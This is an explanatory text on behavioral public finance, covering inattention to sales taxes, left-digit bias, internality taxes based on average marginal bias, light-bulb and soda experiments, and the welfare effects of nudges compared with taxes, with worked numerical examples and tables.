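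Measuring the variance was harder because people's answers fluctuated so much that estimating theta for each person would have mixed real differences with noise. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones instead asked participants whether they would have chosen higher tag prices if there had been no tax. In the standard-tax group, average theta was about 1.10 among the 6% who said "yes", 0.44 among the 56% who said "maybe a little", and −0.17 among the 38% who said "no". The last figure is not statistically different from zero.

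Differences between these three groups give a minimum for the variance, because people within each group may differ too. After allowing for differences in prices and tax rates, the minimum was 0.132 for the standard tax. Adding this to 0.0625, the square of the average theta, makes the mean of theta squared roughly three times what it would be if everyone had the average theta. In the example with a slope of 100 and a $1 tax, the burden rises from about $3 to almost $10. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones report an increase of over 200% for the standard tax and over 40% for the triple tax. The variance estimate is uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.05, would raise the burden from the standard tax by around 80%.

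The burden grows faster if people pay more attention as the tax rises. Suppose everyone has the same theta, and the government raises the tax from $1 to $3. If theta stayed at 0.25, the burden would rise by $25, from about $3 to $28. If theta doubles to 0.5, the burden rises by about $109, to $112.50, because people respond to more of the new tax and also to part of the old one that they had been ignoring. An analyst who measured theta only at the existing tax rate would therefore badly underestimate the burden of a large increase. The long-run effect could be smaller, since the participants may have paid extra attention because a triple tax was unusual, or larger, since people may need time to adjust to a new rate.

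### What does a whole-dollar answer mean?

All these calculations assume that a good's worth to someone is the highest price they would pay for it without tax. Patel (2026), in *Left-Digit Bias*, uses the same experimental data to question this assumption. Demand often drops sharply when a price reaches a whole dollar, and in a field experiment at the ride-sharing company Lyft, about half the fall in demand as prices rose came at whole-dollar boundaries. Patel adapts the earlier model of price-based attention, in which some people consider a product only below a threshold price, by assuming that the threshold is always a whole dollar. If these people consider the product, they take full account of the tax.

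Suppose a man with a $5 threshold values a detergent at $5.40. Without tax, the highest price he gives is $5, because he won't consider anything more expensive. With a 10% tax, he gives $4.91, which comes to $5.40 at the register. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones would conclude that the detergent is worth $5 to him and that he noticed about a fifth of the tax. On Patel's account, he noticed all of it, and only his answer with the tax reveals his valuation.

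If the tag price is $4.95, the tax stops him from buying. He loses 5 cents of surplus on the first reading and 45 cents on Patel's.

A tax can therefore cause a large loss even when people respond weakly to it. Patel imagines a second customer who also gives $5 as his highest price without tax, but who values the detergent at $6. This customer keeps buying at $4.95 plus tax. If both men really valued the detergent at $5 and noticed the tax, both would stop buying and the total loss would be 10 cents. On Patel's account, only one stops, but the total loss is 45 cents.

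About 13% of the no-tax answers were whole-dollar amounts from $2 to $14, and Patel treats all of them as thresholds. For these answers alone, a 10% tax on a product priced at $3.99 causes an average loss 11 to 16 times as large as on the original reading. The ratio is high partly because someone who values the product at $4 would lose only one cent of surplus by not buying it. The average loss, which includes people whose purchases don't change, rises from less than a tenth of a cent to about one cent. At a price of $3.95, the average loss is only about three to four times as large.

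The data partly fit Patel's account. Fixed thresholds can explain why people respond more fully to larger taxes, since the threshold may still be the binding limit under a small tax but not under a large one. Among people who gave whole-dollar answers, the average response was 0.27 for the standard tax and 0.38 for the triple tax, though this difference was not statistically significant. But the triple tax also moved some answers from one whole dollar to a lower one, and Patel's model can't explain that as a real change in what people would pay. Patel also notes that fixed thresholds can't account for people who overreact to taxes, whom Morrison and Taubinsky later found.

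Rounding is a simpler explanation for at least some of these answers. In the group that never faced a tax, only a third of the people who gave a whole-dollar answer the second time had given the same answer the first time. Someone with a fixed threshold should have given the same answer both times. If people were just rounding, a product they priced at $5 could be worth slightly more or less to them, and we would have no reason to expect the true losses to be many times larger.

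The supermarket experiment gives Patel's argument more support. In a 2014 reanalysis, which Patel cites, Lydia Ashton found that including the tax in the price reduced demand strongly only when it pushed the price past a whole dollar. For example, the tax takes a $4.79 lipstick to $5.14, but a $4.29 one only to $4.61. If shoppers simply overlook taxes, showing the total should reduce sales of both. Ashton's result suggests that people may also respond oddly to prices they can see, which casts doubt on the assumption that their choices reveal their preferences when the full price is shown.

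Patel would instead trust some of the choices people make with the tax, because they usually shop with sales tax added at the register and most of them know the rate, while shopping without the tax is unfamiliar. But people can still choose badly in a familiar setting. The students who left the tax out of their totals were looking at the kind of price tag they saw every week.

Even if economists agreed that whole-dollar prices distort choices, they would still need to know in which direction. Suppose someone buys a product at $9.99 but not at $10. She may value it at $9.80 and misread $9.99 as about $9.70, so her mistake is buying it at $9.99. Or she may value it at $10.40 and ignore anything priced at $10 or more, so her mistake is not buying it at $10. Raising the price from $9.99 to $10 helps her in the first case and harms her in the second. Experiments on whether people misperceive or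 misremember such prices have had mixed results.

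## How are biases measured in money and corrected by taxes?

When people buy something because they overestimate what it is worth to them, a higher price can make them better off. Economists call a cost that people impose on themselves and fail to take into account an internality, by analogy with an externality, a cost that falls on others. Governments can tax internalities, just as they can tax externalities such as pollution. To set the rate of an internality tax, an economist has to express the bias in money.

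### Value plus bias

*A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon, 2012) adds a bias term, γ, to the standard model of demand. In the standard model, a person buys a good when v > p, where v is the good's dollar value to them and p is its price. With the bias, they buy when v + γ > p. The approach is "reduced-form" because γ measures how far the bias shifts the choice, whatever the psychology behind it.

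Claudia, who mistook a $25 paperback for a $35 hardback, has a γ of $10. She buys the book at $30 because 25 + 10 is more than 30, just as an unbiased buyer would if the price were $20. Her price-metric bias is $10, the price change that would alter an unbiased person's demand as much as the bias does. If the government adds a $10 tax, she compares 25 + 10 with 40 and doesn't buy. The tax cancels the bias, so she makes the choice she would have made without the tax if she had known the book was a paperback.

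Many biases fit this form. If a drink will do $1 of harm to a man's health and he counts only 60 cents of it because the harm comes later, his γ is 40 cents. For a shopper who accounts for only a fraction θ of a tax t, γ is (1 − θ)t. If people undervalue a good, γ is negative and a subsidy can correct the bias.

An analyst still has to decide what belongs in γ. Mullainathan and colleagues exclude loss aversion because they treat it as part of how people experience an outcome. Someone persuaded by Oprea's experiments would include much of it.

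Bias also changes what economists can infer from how people respond to a price. Mullainathan and colleagues cite a study of cholesterol drugs in which a $10 rise in patients' payments reduced use about as much among those at high risk as among those at much lower risk. The usual conclusion would be that the drug was worth little to the patients who stopped, but it is hard to believe that those at high risk had little to gain from it.

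### The best single tax

Bernheim and Taubinsky derive the best tax by asking what happens when the government raises it slightly. Suppose a good costs p to make and sells for p plus a tax of t. Suppose also that buying it affects nobody else, the government returns the revenue to the public in equal payments, and a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

If the tax rises by a cent, people who still buy pay a cent more, but the public gets that money back. The only other effect is on people who stop buying. They were on the margin, where v + γ = p + t, so the good was worth p + t − γ to them. Since it cost p to make, each purchase they give up raises welfare by γ − t.

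Raising the tax therefore helps as long as the average γ of the people who stop buying is greater than t. The best tax equals that average, which economists call the average marginal bias:

**t\* = γ̄ = (S₁γ₁ + S₂γ₂) / (S₁ + S₂)**

There are two groups, and S is the number of purchases each group gives up for every $1 rise in price. A group that responds more strongly to the price gets more weight because the tax changes more of its choices.

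Suppose half the buyers of a soft drink know what it does to their health. They have no bias and buy 10 fewer bottles for each 10-cent rise in price. The other half overvalue each bottle by 60 cents and buy 20 fewer for the same rise. The simple average of the two biases is 30 cents, but the average marginal bias is (10 × 0 + 20 × 60) / 30 = 40 cents.

If demand is linear, each group's loss is half the slope of its demand times the square of the error that remains in the price it acts on. That error is the whole tax for the informed group and 60 cents minus the tax for the uninformed group.

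| Tax per bottle | Loss to informed buyers | Loss to uninformed buyers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $36 | $36 |
| 30 cents | $4.50 | $9 | $13.50 |
| 40 cents | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 60 cents | $18 | $0 | $18 |

No single tax can remove the last $12. At 40 cents, informed buyers give up 40 bottles they would have been right to buy, while uninformed buyers still buy 40 too many. The total number sold is right, but 40 of the bottles go to uninformed buyers instead of informed ones.

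If the uninformed group bought only 5 fewer bottles for each 10-cent rise, the best tax would fall to 20 cents, although their bias would be the same. So a larger bias doesn't always justify a larger tax. Mullainathan and colleagues give the example of people who think so little about calories that they would buy chocolate at almost any price. A tax high enough to change their minds would also deter many people who had weighed the calories properly.

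A small tax is still worthwhile if some of the people who overvalue the good respond to it. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin made this point about present-biased consumers in 2006. In the soft drink example, a one-cent tax saves the uninformed group about $1.19 and costs the informed group half a cent in total, because the few bottles the informed group gives up were barely worth buying.

Mullainathan and colleagues show that a government that knows the exact bias can sometimes do better with two charges than with one. For the drink that does $1 of harm later, the government could charge $1 at purchase and refund it when the harm arrives. Someone who gives the future its full weight would ignore both payments because they add up to zero. The man who counts later dollars as 60 cents would see 60 cents of harm and a 60-cent refund. These cancel out and leave the $1 charge, so he would choose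 as though he had counted all the harm. This scheme seems hard to run for soft drinks, but many utility companies do something similar when they pay part of the cost of an energy-saving improvement and recover the money through later bills.

### Before and after information

To use the formula, an economist needs to know the bias of people who are close to indifferent, since theirs are the choices the tax will change. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, designed an experiment to measure this bias for light bulbs.

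At the time, most buyers chose between traditional incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent ones. A fluorescent bulb used a quarter of the electricity and saved about $5 a year, yet in 2010 Americans had put them in only 28% of the household sockets that could take them. The United States and many other countries had passed efficiency rules that banned traditional bulbs. The official American analysis estimated that the rules would save consumers $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years. These savings overstate the benefit if people had good reasons to prefer the old bulbs, such as the quality of the light.

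In the experiment, 1,533 people from a nationally representative online panel each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescents at 15 different combinations of prices. The treatment group then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, and took a quiz on the $40 difference. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Both groups then made the 15 choices in a second round. Some of the treatment group had skipped the first round so that the researchers could check whether it affected the second. The researchers carried out one of each person's choices.

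Information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. When both packages cost the same, it raised the fluorescent bulb's share of choices by 12 percentage points, to about 77%.

Among people who, before receiving information, would have switched to the fluorescent bulb for a discount of up to $1, the information raised valuations of the bulb by an average of $2.11. That is their average bias, if their choices after receiving it were right. But a $2.11 subsidy would also win over people who had needed a larger discount, and their bias may be different. The researchers therefore looked for a subsidy equal to the average bias of the people it would make indifferent between the bulbs. They found that it was about $3, slightly more than many electric utilities were offering.

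A ban works like an unlimited subsidy, since it changes the choice of everyone who prefers incandescents. Nearly a quarter of the treatment group still chose them at equal prices, and many would have paid substantially more for them. In most of the study's calculations, a ban would harm these people more than it would help those who had overlooked the running costs.

Economists often estimate bias in an easier way, by finding the price cut that would change total sales as much as information does, as Chetty and colleagues did with their supermarket tags. For the light bulbs, this method gives $0.94, less than half the $2.11 measured directly. For example, suppose information leads ten people to switch to the fluorescent bulb and ten others, who had overrated it, to switch away. Total sales stay the same, so the method gives a bias of zero. But a subsidy could still benefit the first ten by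 getting them to switch, and it wouldn't change what the second ten buy, because they were already buying fluorescent bulbs.

These results depend on the assumption that people choose correctly once they have the information, and that the information only corrected their beliefs and drew their attention to the cost. Allcott and Taubinsky call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For instance, participants might have felt pressured to pick the greener bulb, but those who were more susceptible to social pressure did not respond more strongly to the information. Results were also similar for people who read about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks, such as its mercury content and slow warm-up, and for people who had skipped the first round of choices.

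The experiment could also have missed some of the bias. Some people in the treatment group still had wrong beliefs about the savings at the end, and the effect was 30% larger among those whose beliefs were correct. The information also might not help people who neglect a cost because it comes in many small payments. The researchers' subsidy formula can include other biases and external harms, but they set these to zero in their main calculation.

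A second experiment, at a large home improvement store, found no significant effect of information on which bulbs shoppers bought. The results rule out, with 90% confidence, an increase of more than about 5 percentage points in the fluorescent bulb's share. Shoppers without the extra information may have learned enough from what the store already provided, or the information may have had less effect in a busier setting. If real shoppers have a smaller bias than the online participants, the case for a ban is even weaker, and the case for a $3 subsidy is weaker too.

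### Comparing soda drinkers

To study sugary drinks, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky compared people who differed in what they knew about nutrition and in how well they controlled what they drank. They didn't rely on an information screen because it can't give someone self-control. The reasoning is similar to that behind comparing pharmacists with other buyers of headache remedies.

The researchers measured knowledge with a standard nutrition questionnaire. To measure self-control, they asked people whether they drank more sugary drinks than they should, and asked their spouses the same question about them. The benchmark was, in effect, people who knew a lot about nutrition and who, according to themselves and their spouses, did not drink too many sugary drinks.

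The next step is to turn extra consumption into money. Price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, so dividing the percentage increase in consumption by the elasticity gives the percentage price cut that would have had the same effect. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, bias raises consumption by 30% and the elasticity is 1.5, so the bias has the same effect as a 20% price cut. For a drink that costs 5 cents an ounce, the bias is one cent an ounce.

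The most common rate among American cities that tax sugary drinks is one cent an ounce. Allcott and colleagues calculate that such taxes improve welfare and that the best nationwide rate may be higher.

An advantage of this method is that it does not require estimates of the health costs of sugary drinks or the strength of people's present bias. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi needed both estimates in an earlier study of cigarettes. They took the health costs from medical research and the strength of the bias from other kinds of decisions, so an error in either would have changed the tax.

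The main objection to the comparison is that the benchmark group may have different tastes. People who care a lot about their health may learn more about nutrition and also enjoy soda less. If taste explained half of the 30% difference in the example, the bias would be half a cent an ounce, and a tax of one cent would be too high. The light-bulb experiment avoids this problem because it compares the same people before and after they receive information.

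Allcott and colleagues tried to address the objection by asking people how much they liked various sugary drinks and how important their health was to them. They then compared people who gave similar answers but differed in knowledge or self-control. This removes the most obvious differences in taste, though two people who give cola the same rating may not enjoy it equally. The researchers also adjusted for errors in how the questionnaires measured knowledge and self-control, which would otherwise tend to make the bias look smaller than it is.

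Another difficulty is that the self-control questions rely on people's stated wishes. Economists have used similar evidence to argue that people save too little, since many save less over a year than they had said they wanted to. Mullainathan and colleagues point out that using such answers to measure welfare means assuming that people reveal what they really want in surveys. But the answers can be unreliable because people don't have to act on them. A man who says he drinks more soda than he should may wish he drank less, or he may only be repeating what doctors say. His wife's answer is a useful check on his honesty, but it may reflect what she would like him to drink.

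Bernheim and Taubinsky note that even if everyone answers honestly, the benchmark depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who struggle with self-control would, if they could commit in advance, drink as much as similar people who don't struggle. The second is that these advance commitments, rather than the choices people make when they are thirsty, show what is good for them.

### When poorer people buy more

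So far, the calculations have treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Poorer Americans buy a disproportionate share of cigarettes and sugary drinks, so a government that wants to help them may worry about taxing these goods.

Suppose the uninformed soft drink buyers in the earlier example are also poorer, and the government values an extra dollar at $1.20 for them and 80 cents for the informed group. Correcting a 60-cent mistake by a poorer buyer is now worth 72 cents, which by itself raises the best tax from 40 cents to 48.

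But if poorer people buy more bottles, they also pay more of the tax, while the revenue still comes back in equal payments. In this example, the best tax falls by about 7 cents for every 100 bottles by which the poorer group's purchases exceed the other group's. If the difference is 300 bottles, the best tax is 28 cents. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the general formula, which we can write as:

**t\* = γ̄ᵍ − Cov(x, g) / S**

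The first term is the average marginal bias, with each person's mistake weighted by g, the value the government puts on an extra dollar for that person. Cov(x, g) is the covariance between purchases, x, and g, and is positive when poorer people buy more. S is now the average drop in purchases per person for each $1 rise in price. If S is small, the tax changes few choices and mostly takes money from buyers.

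This can even make a subsidy better than a tax. In an early model of addiction by Bernheim and Rangel, cues in a person's surroundings trigger compulsive use that does not respond to price. A tax would not correct this use and would take money from people whose addiction has already made them poorer, so the best policy in the model is to subsidize the drug.

Gruber and Kőszegi reached a much more favorable conclusion about cigarette taxes because they found that poorer smokers do respond strongly to price. If a 1% price rise reduces smoking by more than 1%, smokers spend less on cigarettes. If their present bias is also strong enough, a tax could make poorer smokers better off even before the government spends any of the revenue on them. The disagreement is about when people respond to price. If smokers cut back only when they are calm and still smoke compulsively after a cue, a strong overall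 response would not show that the tax was correcting their mistakes.

A government might also leave the tax at the level that best corrects the bias and compensate poorer people another way. Some American cities have set aside revenue from sugary drink taxes for programs such as free preschool. According to Lockwood and Taubinsky's *Regressive Sin Taxes*, whether changes to income tax can also compensate poorer people depends on why they buy more of the taxed good. If people buy less soda as they earn more, a soda tax slightly increases the reward for earning more. The government can then tax high earners more without reducing the overall incentive to work. If people with low earnings simply like soda more, and would keep buying it on a higher income, the soda tax creates no extra incentive for a higher income tax to offset. The adjustment also fails if people don't notice how the soda tax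 affects the reward for earning more.

Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix's *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* (2020) combines many of these considerations in a framework that allows for many goods, many kinds of bias, and any pattern of substitution between goods. Bernheim and Taubinsky base their simple two-good model on an earlier version of it. Substitution matters because people who give up one drink may buy another. Suppose people overvalue each bottle of soda by 60 cents, and for every two bottles they give up, they buy one more bottle of a fruit drink that they overvalue by 40 cents. Giving up a bottle of soda then corrects 60 cents of error but adds 20 cents of error from the extra fruit drink, so the best soda tax is 40 cents if the fruit drink is untaxed.

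Farhi and Gabaix also show that biases can undermine the usual advice to tax a harm directly. Economists would normally tax electricity to deal with the pollution it causes, but people who ignore running costs when they buy a refrigerator will ignore the tax too. Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky found in 2014 that the best policy in such a case combines a subsidy for efficient appliances with an energy tax lower than the harm that energy use does to others. The subsidy helps inattentive buyers but leads attentive ones to spend too much on efficiency. Lowering the energy tax discourages this overspending and has less effect on inattentive buyers, who largely overlook the tax when choosing an appliance.

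## When does a nudge make people better off?

Governments also try to correct mistakes with what economists call nudges, measures that change behavior without changing people's options or the prices they face. Examples include warnings on cigarette packs, reminders about flu shots and reports that tell households how much electricity their neighbors use.

Researchers often call a nudge successful if it moves average behavior in the intended direction, for example if a warning label reduces soda sales where people drink too much. But total sales don't show who stopped buying. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, imagine a market with two kinds of people. "Inattentives" drink too much because they don't think about their health, while "health nuts" already drink the amount that is best for them. If inattentives ignored the label and health nuts worried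 about it so much that they gave up drinks they were right to enjoy, sales would fall without making anyone better off.

### The average and the spread

We can use the earlier model to work out when this happens. In that model, a person overvalues a good by γ and pays a tax of t. Suppose producers' prices are fixed, buying the good affects nobody else, and the person buys S fewer items for each $1 rise in price.

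As in the soft drink example, the person's loss is then ½ × S × (γ − t)², where γ − t is the error that the tax leaves uncorrected.

To find the average loss across people with the same S, we need the mean of (γ − t)². As with attention to taxes, the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Everyone pays the same tax, so it doesn't affect the variance:

**average loss = ½ × S × [(average bias − tax)² + variance of bias]**

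A nudge changes people's biases. It can bring the average closer to zero and still do harm, if it increases the variance by enough.

For example, suppose Omar and Helen each buy one fewer bottle of soda a month for every 10-cent rise in price. Omar overvalues each bottle by 60 cents, and Helen has no bias. A new warning label has no effect on Omar, but it makes Helen undervalue each bottle by 40 cents, so she buys four fewer bottles a month.

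| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's bias | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| Helen's bias | 0 | −40 cents |
| Average bias | 30 cents | 10 cents |
| Variance of bias (dollars squared) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Total monthly loss, no tax | $1.80 | $2.60 |
| Total monthly loss, best tax | $0.90 | $2.50 |

The label reduces both sales and average bias, but it makes the pair 80 cents a month worse off.

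A nudge can also help people without changing total sales. Suppose two people overvalue a bottle by 40 cents and a third undervalues it by 40 cents. Accurate information halves the first two people's errors and removes the third person's. The first two each buy two fewer bottles and the third buys four more, so total sales stay the same, but the three people's combined loss from these errors falls from $2.40 to 40 cents.

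### Nudges on top of taxes

The best single tax equals the average bias, which makes the first term in the formula zero. Only the variance then matters, so it makes no difference whether a nudge raises or lowers average consumption. In the example, the best tax is 30 cents without the label and 10 cents with it. With these taxes, the label costs Omar and Helen $1.60 a month, twice as much as with no tax.

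With the best tax in place, a nudge can do harm even if it corrects one person's mistake and affects nobody else. Suppose Omar and Helen both overvalue each bottle by 60 cents. A 60-cent tax offsets both mistakes, so there is no loss. If a label then removes only Helen's bias, no single tax suits them both, and the best the government can do is lower the tax to 30 cents, which leaves a loss of 90 cents. Without any tax, the same label would have cut their loss from $3.60 to $1.80.

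The average effect also matters less when producers' prices respond to demand. If the supply of a good is fixed, as with concert seats, a label can change only who gets it.

### Labels on cars and drinks

Allcott and colleagues tested labels in two online experiments. In the first, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing a sedan for three years. They chose between a car that got 23 miles per gallon and similar ones that got 30, at a range of prices.

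To measure bias, the researchers asked participants what they would pay for each car if gas were free, then subtracted the cost of gas based on each person's mileage and fuel price. Suppose a woman would pay $100 a year more for the 23-mpg car than for the other car if gas were free, but it would use $300 more gas a year. The 23-mpg car is then worth $200 a year less to her. If she would accept it for a discount of only $50, her bias is $150. Participants earned more when their choices fit these calculated values.

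Participants then chose again. Some saw a label showing either miles per gallon, average fuel costs, their own fuel costs, or an official environmental certificate. A control group saw no label.

In the second experiment, 2,619 people chose between their favorite sugary drinks and sugar-free ones with similar flavors. The researchers shipped drinks to about a fifth of the participants. The experiment tested three labels: an enlarged nutrition panel, a warning in the shape of a stop sign, and a graphic warning. The researchers estimated bias from questions about nutrition and self-control, using the method from the earlier study of soda drinkers.

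People's answers change between rounds even without a label, so the researchers compared how widely the changes varied with and without labels. They attributed the extra variation to the labels.

| | Cars, per year | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias toward the more harmful option | $135 | $2.56 |
| Average extra harm to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average fall in what people would pay for it | $59 | $0.43 |
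| Standard deviation of the label's effect | $174 | $0.86 |
| Welfare effect with no tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| The same, if the label affected everyone equally | +$4.36 | +$0.18 |
| Welfare effect with the best tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

The labels moved average choices in the intended direction in both experiments, but their effects varied widely between people. With no tax, this variation eliminated the benefit for cars and reduced it by more than a third for drinks. With the best tax, the labels lowered welfare in both experiments.

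The welfare effects of the car labels are very uncertain because they depend on whether the labels had larger effects on more biased people, which the researchers could barely measure. Changing their estimate by one standard error would move the welfare effect by about $13 a year in either direction, so we can't tell whether the labels helped or harmed people.

The drinks estimates are more precise, but they depend on the questionnaires measuring bias and not taste. The estimates suggest that the labels worked least well on the people with the largest biases. The graphic warning had the largest average effect, but its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank more sugary drinks than they should was little more than a third of its effect on everyone else. Judging by the point estimates, the graphic warning increased welfare less than the nutrition panel did, although it reduced demand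 more.

Some people also found the graphic warning unpleasant. On average, participants said they would pay about $1 to keep it off a 12-pack, and about $2 to have the nutrition panel. These answers were hypothetical, and the welfare figures in the table exclude them.

### What energy savings leave out

A nudge can have downsides even for people who respond to it sensibly. Millions of households receive home energy reports, letters that compare their energy use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. Regulators usually compare the value of the energy saved with the cost of sending the letters. This leaves out the burden on families, who may save energy by living in a colder house, paying for insulation or spending time adjusting the thermostat.

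Why people respond to a letter matters too. Suppose a letter leads a family to use $5 less gas. If they learn from it that they have been heating an empty room, they gain almost the full $5. If they already knew what their heating cost and cut back out of guilt, they lose warmth that was worth at least $5 to them, and may still feel guilty about the gas they use. The economist Edward Glaeser has compared nudges that work through guilt to a tax on emotions that raises no revenue.

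Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured all these costs and benefits together by finding out what households would pay for the letters. They worked with a gas utility in New York State, which sent up to four letters to about half of 19,929 households over one winter. The recipients then made choices such as one between a $10 check and a $9 check with four more letters the next winter. Anyone who chose the letters valued them at $1 or more. Some choices let people give up money to avoid the letters, and the utility acted on the answers.

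The research network J-PAL summarizes the study in *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. Households would pay an average of $2.80 for a second year of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% didn't want the reports even for free. Saving the energy cost households about $2.10 in money, time, comfort and unpleasant feelings, which implies that they saved about $4.90 on gas. After allowing for these costs, the reports raised welfare by 77 cents per household. Ignoring the costs would have made the estimated gain almost four times as high.

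When the survey reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbors, they were willing to pay 69 cents less on average. Heavy energy users were also more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

This method assumes that households can judge what the reports are worth to them. That assumption is more reasonable because they had already received the reports for a winter. But someone who underestimates how much the tips save, or who prefers not to hear that they waste gas, might turn down reports that would do them good. Allcott and Kessler estimate that, if we accept the valuations, targeting the reports at the households with the largest predicted gains would double the increase in welfare.

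### Nudges compared with taxes

A nudge that reduces electricity use by only 5% might do as much as a large tax. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) collected 1,289 estimates of the effects of nudges and prices from 610 studies. For each market, they divided the average effect of nudges by the price elasticity to get the equivalent price change, which is the price change that would affect demand as much as the nudge. For example, nudges reduce household electricity use by 4.75% on average, and a 1% price rise reduces it by 0.45%, so the average nudge has about the same effect as an 11% price rise.

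| Market | Equivalent price change | Benefit per public dollar spent on nudges | Yearly gain from the nudge | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11% rise | $2.03 | $104 | $744 |
| Cigarettes | 28% rise | $19.95 | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccines | 104% cut | $62.14 | $28 | $61 |
| Water | 17% rise | $2.33 | $23 | $26 |
| Alcohol | 34% rise | $4.38 | $196 | $278 |

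The yearly gains are per person or household, in a market that starts with no taxes or subsidies. The average vaccine nudge has as large an effect as making the shot free, although this comparison relies on only nine estimates of how people respond to the price.

Nudges produce larger gains per public dollar than taxes or subsidies in all five markets. After subtracting the dollar spent, a vaccine nudge gains about $61 per dollar, compared with $1.59 for a vaccine subsidy. An electricity nudge gains $1.03 per dollar spent and an electricity tax gains 66 cents per dollar raised, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

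Taxes and subsidies nevertheless produce larger total gains in every market except cigarettes, because a government can raise a tax to the best level. The average electricity nudge has the same effect as a tax of 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. List and colleagues estimate that the best tax is about 20 cents, mostly because of the climate damage from power generation.

They calculate their main welfare figures by assuming that a nudge completely removes the mistake it targets and causes no unpleasant feelings. The equivalent price change, converted into dollars, then equals the average price-metric bias. This treats the size of people's response as the size of their mistake. Helen bought four fewer bottles because of a label, so the method would imply that she had been overvaluing soda by 40 cents and that the label made her 80 cents a month better off, when she actually lost 80 cents.

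List and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming that nudges remove only part of a mistake. They took the proportions from Allcott and colleagues' experiments, using 44% for electricity and water and 17% for the three health markets. If a nudge removes only 17% of a mistake, the mistake is about six times as large as the nudge's effect, so the estimated gains from both taxes and nudges rise. Under this assumption, taxes or subsidies produce larger total gains than nudges in all five markets, including cigarettes.

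These checks still assume that nudges move people toward better choices, and they leave out any increase in the variance of bias. List and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for such an increase would reduce the gains from nudges but not those from taxes. The conclusion that taxes do more good in total is therefore more reliable than the estimates of the gains from nudges or of the benefits per public dollar. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish statistically significant results left the rankings much the same, but it greatly reduced the benefit per dollar of cigarette nudges.

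The results also change if we start from current American taxes. The average cigarette tax is $3.01 a pack, almost exactly the $3.00 that List and colleagues calculate to be best. Adding the average nudge to that tax would lower welfare by about $6 per smoker a year, because smokers who no longer made the mistake would still pay the tax that corrects it.

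## Is inattention a mistake or a sensible saving of effort?

Working out a total price or comparing two energy bills takes effort, and someone who skips that effort may be deciding well. The calculations for overlooked taxes and running costs left this effort out.

Suppose a man renews his phone contract without noticing that another plan would save him $5. A rule that forced him to compare plans would leave him $1 worse off if the comparison took $6 worth of effort, but $4 better off if it took $1 worth. In both cases, we observe only that he paid $5 more than he had to.

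Economists explain this kind of neglect in two ways. One is rational inattention, the theory that people weigh the effort of paying attention to something against the benefit and ignore what isn't worth it. The theory goes back to Christopher Sims, who in 2003 modeled people as having limited capacity to take in information. The other explanation is that people misjudge whether paying attention is worthwhile.

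Benjamin Handel and Joshua Schwartzstein named the two obstacles in 2018. Let b be the average benefit of attending (nobody knows exactly what they will find before they look) and c the cost. Someone who judges both correctly attends whenever b is greater than c, so if they don't attend, c is too high. Handel and Schwartzstein call this a friction. Someone with a mental gap acts on a wrong estimate of b or c. The man with the phone contract has a mental gap if comparing the plans would take $1 worth of effort but he expects it to take $6 worth, or if he wrongly assumes that all plans cost about the same.

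### Adding the cost to the welfare calculation

To allow for effort, the analyst subtracts it from the value of what the person ends up with:

**welfare = V(x) − c × a**

Here x is the chosen option, V is its value in dollars, and a is 1 if the person attends and 0 if not. Getting someone to attend therefore changes their welfare by b − c, where b is the improvement in V and c is the effort of attending, measured in dollars. Under both explanations, the cheaper phone plan is better for the man. They differ only on whether finding it was worth the effort.

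Taubinsky and Rees-Jones left this effort out of their estimates of the excess burden of sales taxes because they had too little evidence to estimate its size, but they note that an analyst can add a term for it. In the earlier example of a $1 tax that a quarter of buyers noticed, the excess burden was $12.50. If 200 shoppers each spend 5 cents' worth of effort working out the tax, the burden rises by $10, to $22.50.

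Noticing a tax can also be worth more to the shopper than to society as a whole. Suppose a shopper values a bar of soap at 5 cents above its pre-tax price, and the tax is $1. Noticing the tax saves her 95 cents, so it makes sense for her to spend 50 cents' worth of effort on it. But the government loses $1 of revenue, so together they are 55 cents worse off.

### Two shoppers with the same demand

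The cost of attention, c, is hard to infer from what people buy. Morrison and Taubinsky (2019), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, model shoppers who start with a rough idea of a tax and can make an effort to learn the exact amount. In this model, a cost of attention and a wrong belief can both lead to the same theta, the share of a tax that people take into account.

For example, Ruth knows that one in five of the things she buys carries a $1 tax, and finding out whether a particular item is taxed takes her 10 cents' worth of effort. Checking helps her only if it stops a purchase she would regret. If a detergent is worth 40 cents more to her than its pre-tax price, buying it with the tax would leave her 60 cents worse off. A one-in-five chance of avoiding that loss is worth 12 cents, so she checks, and doesn't buy if it is taxed. If the detergent is worth 60 cents more to her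 than its pre-tax price, she stands to lose only 40 cents. Checking is then worth 8 cents, so she buys without checking. The break-even point is 50 cents, so she buys a taxed item only if it is worth at least that much more to her than its pre-tax price, which gives her a theta of 0.5.

Leo is certain that the tax is 50 cents. He could correct his mistake with a penny's worth of effort, but he sees no reason to check. He buys a taxed item only if it is worth at least 50 cents more to him than its pre-tax price, so his theta is also 0.5.

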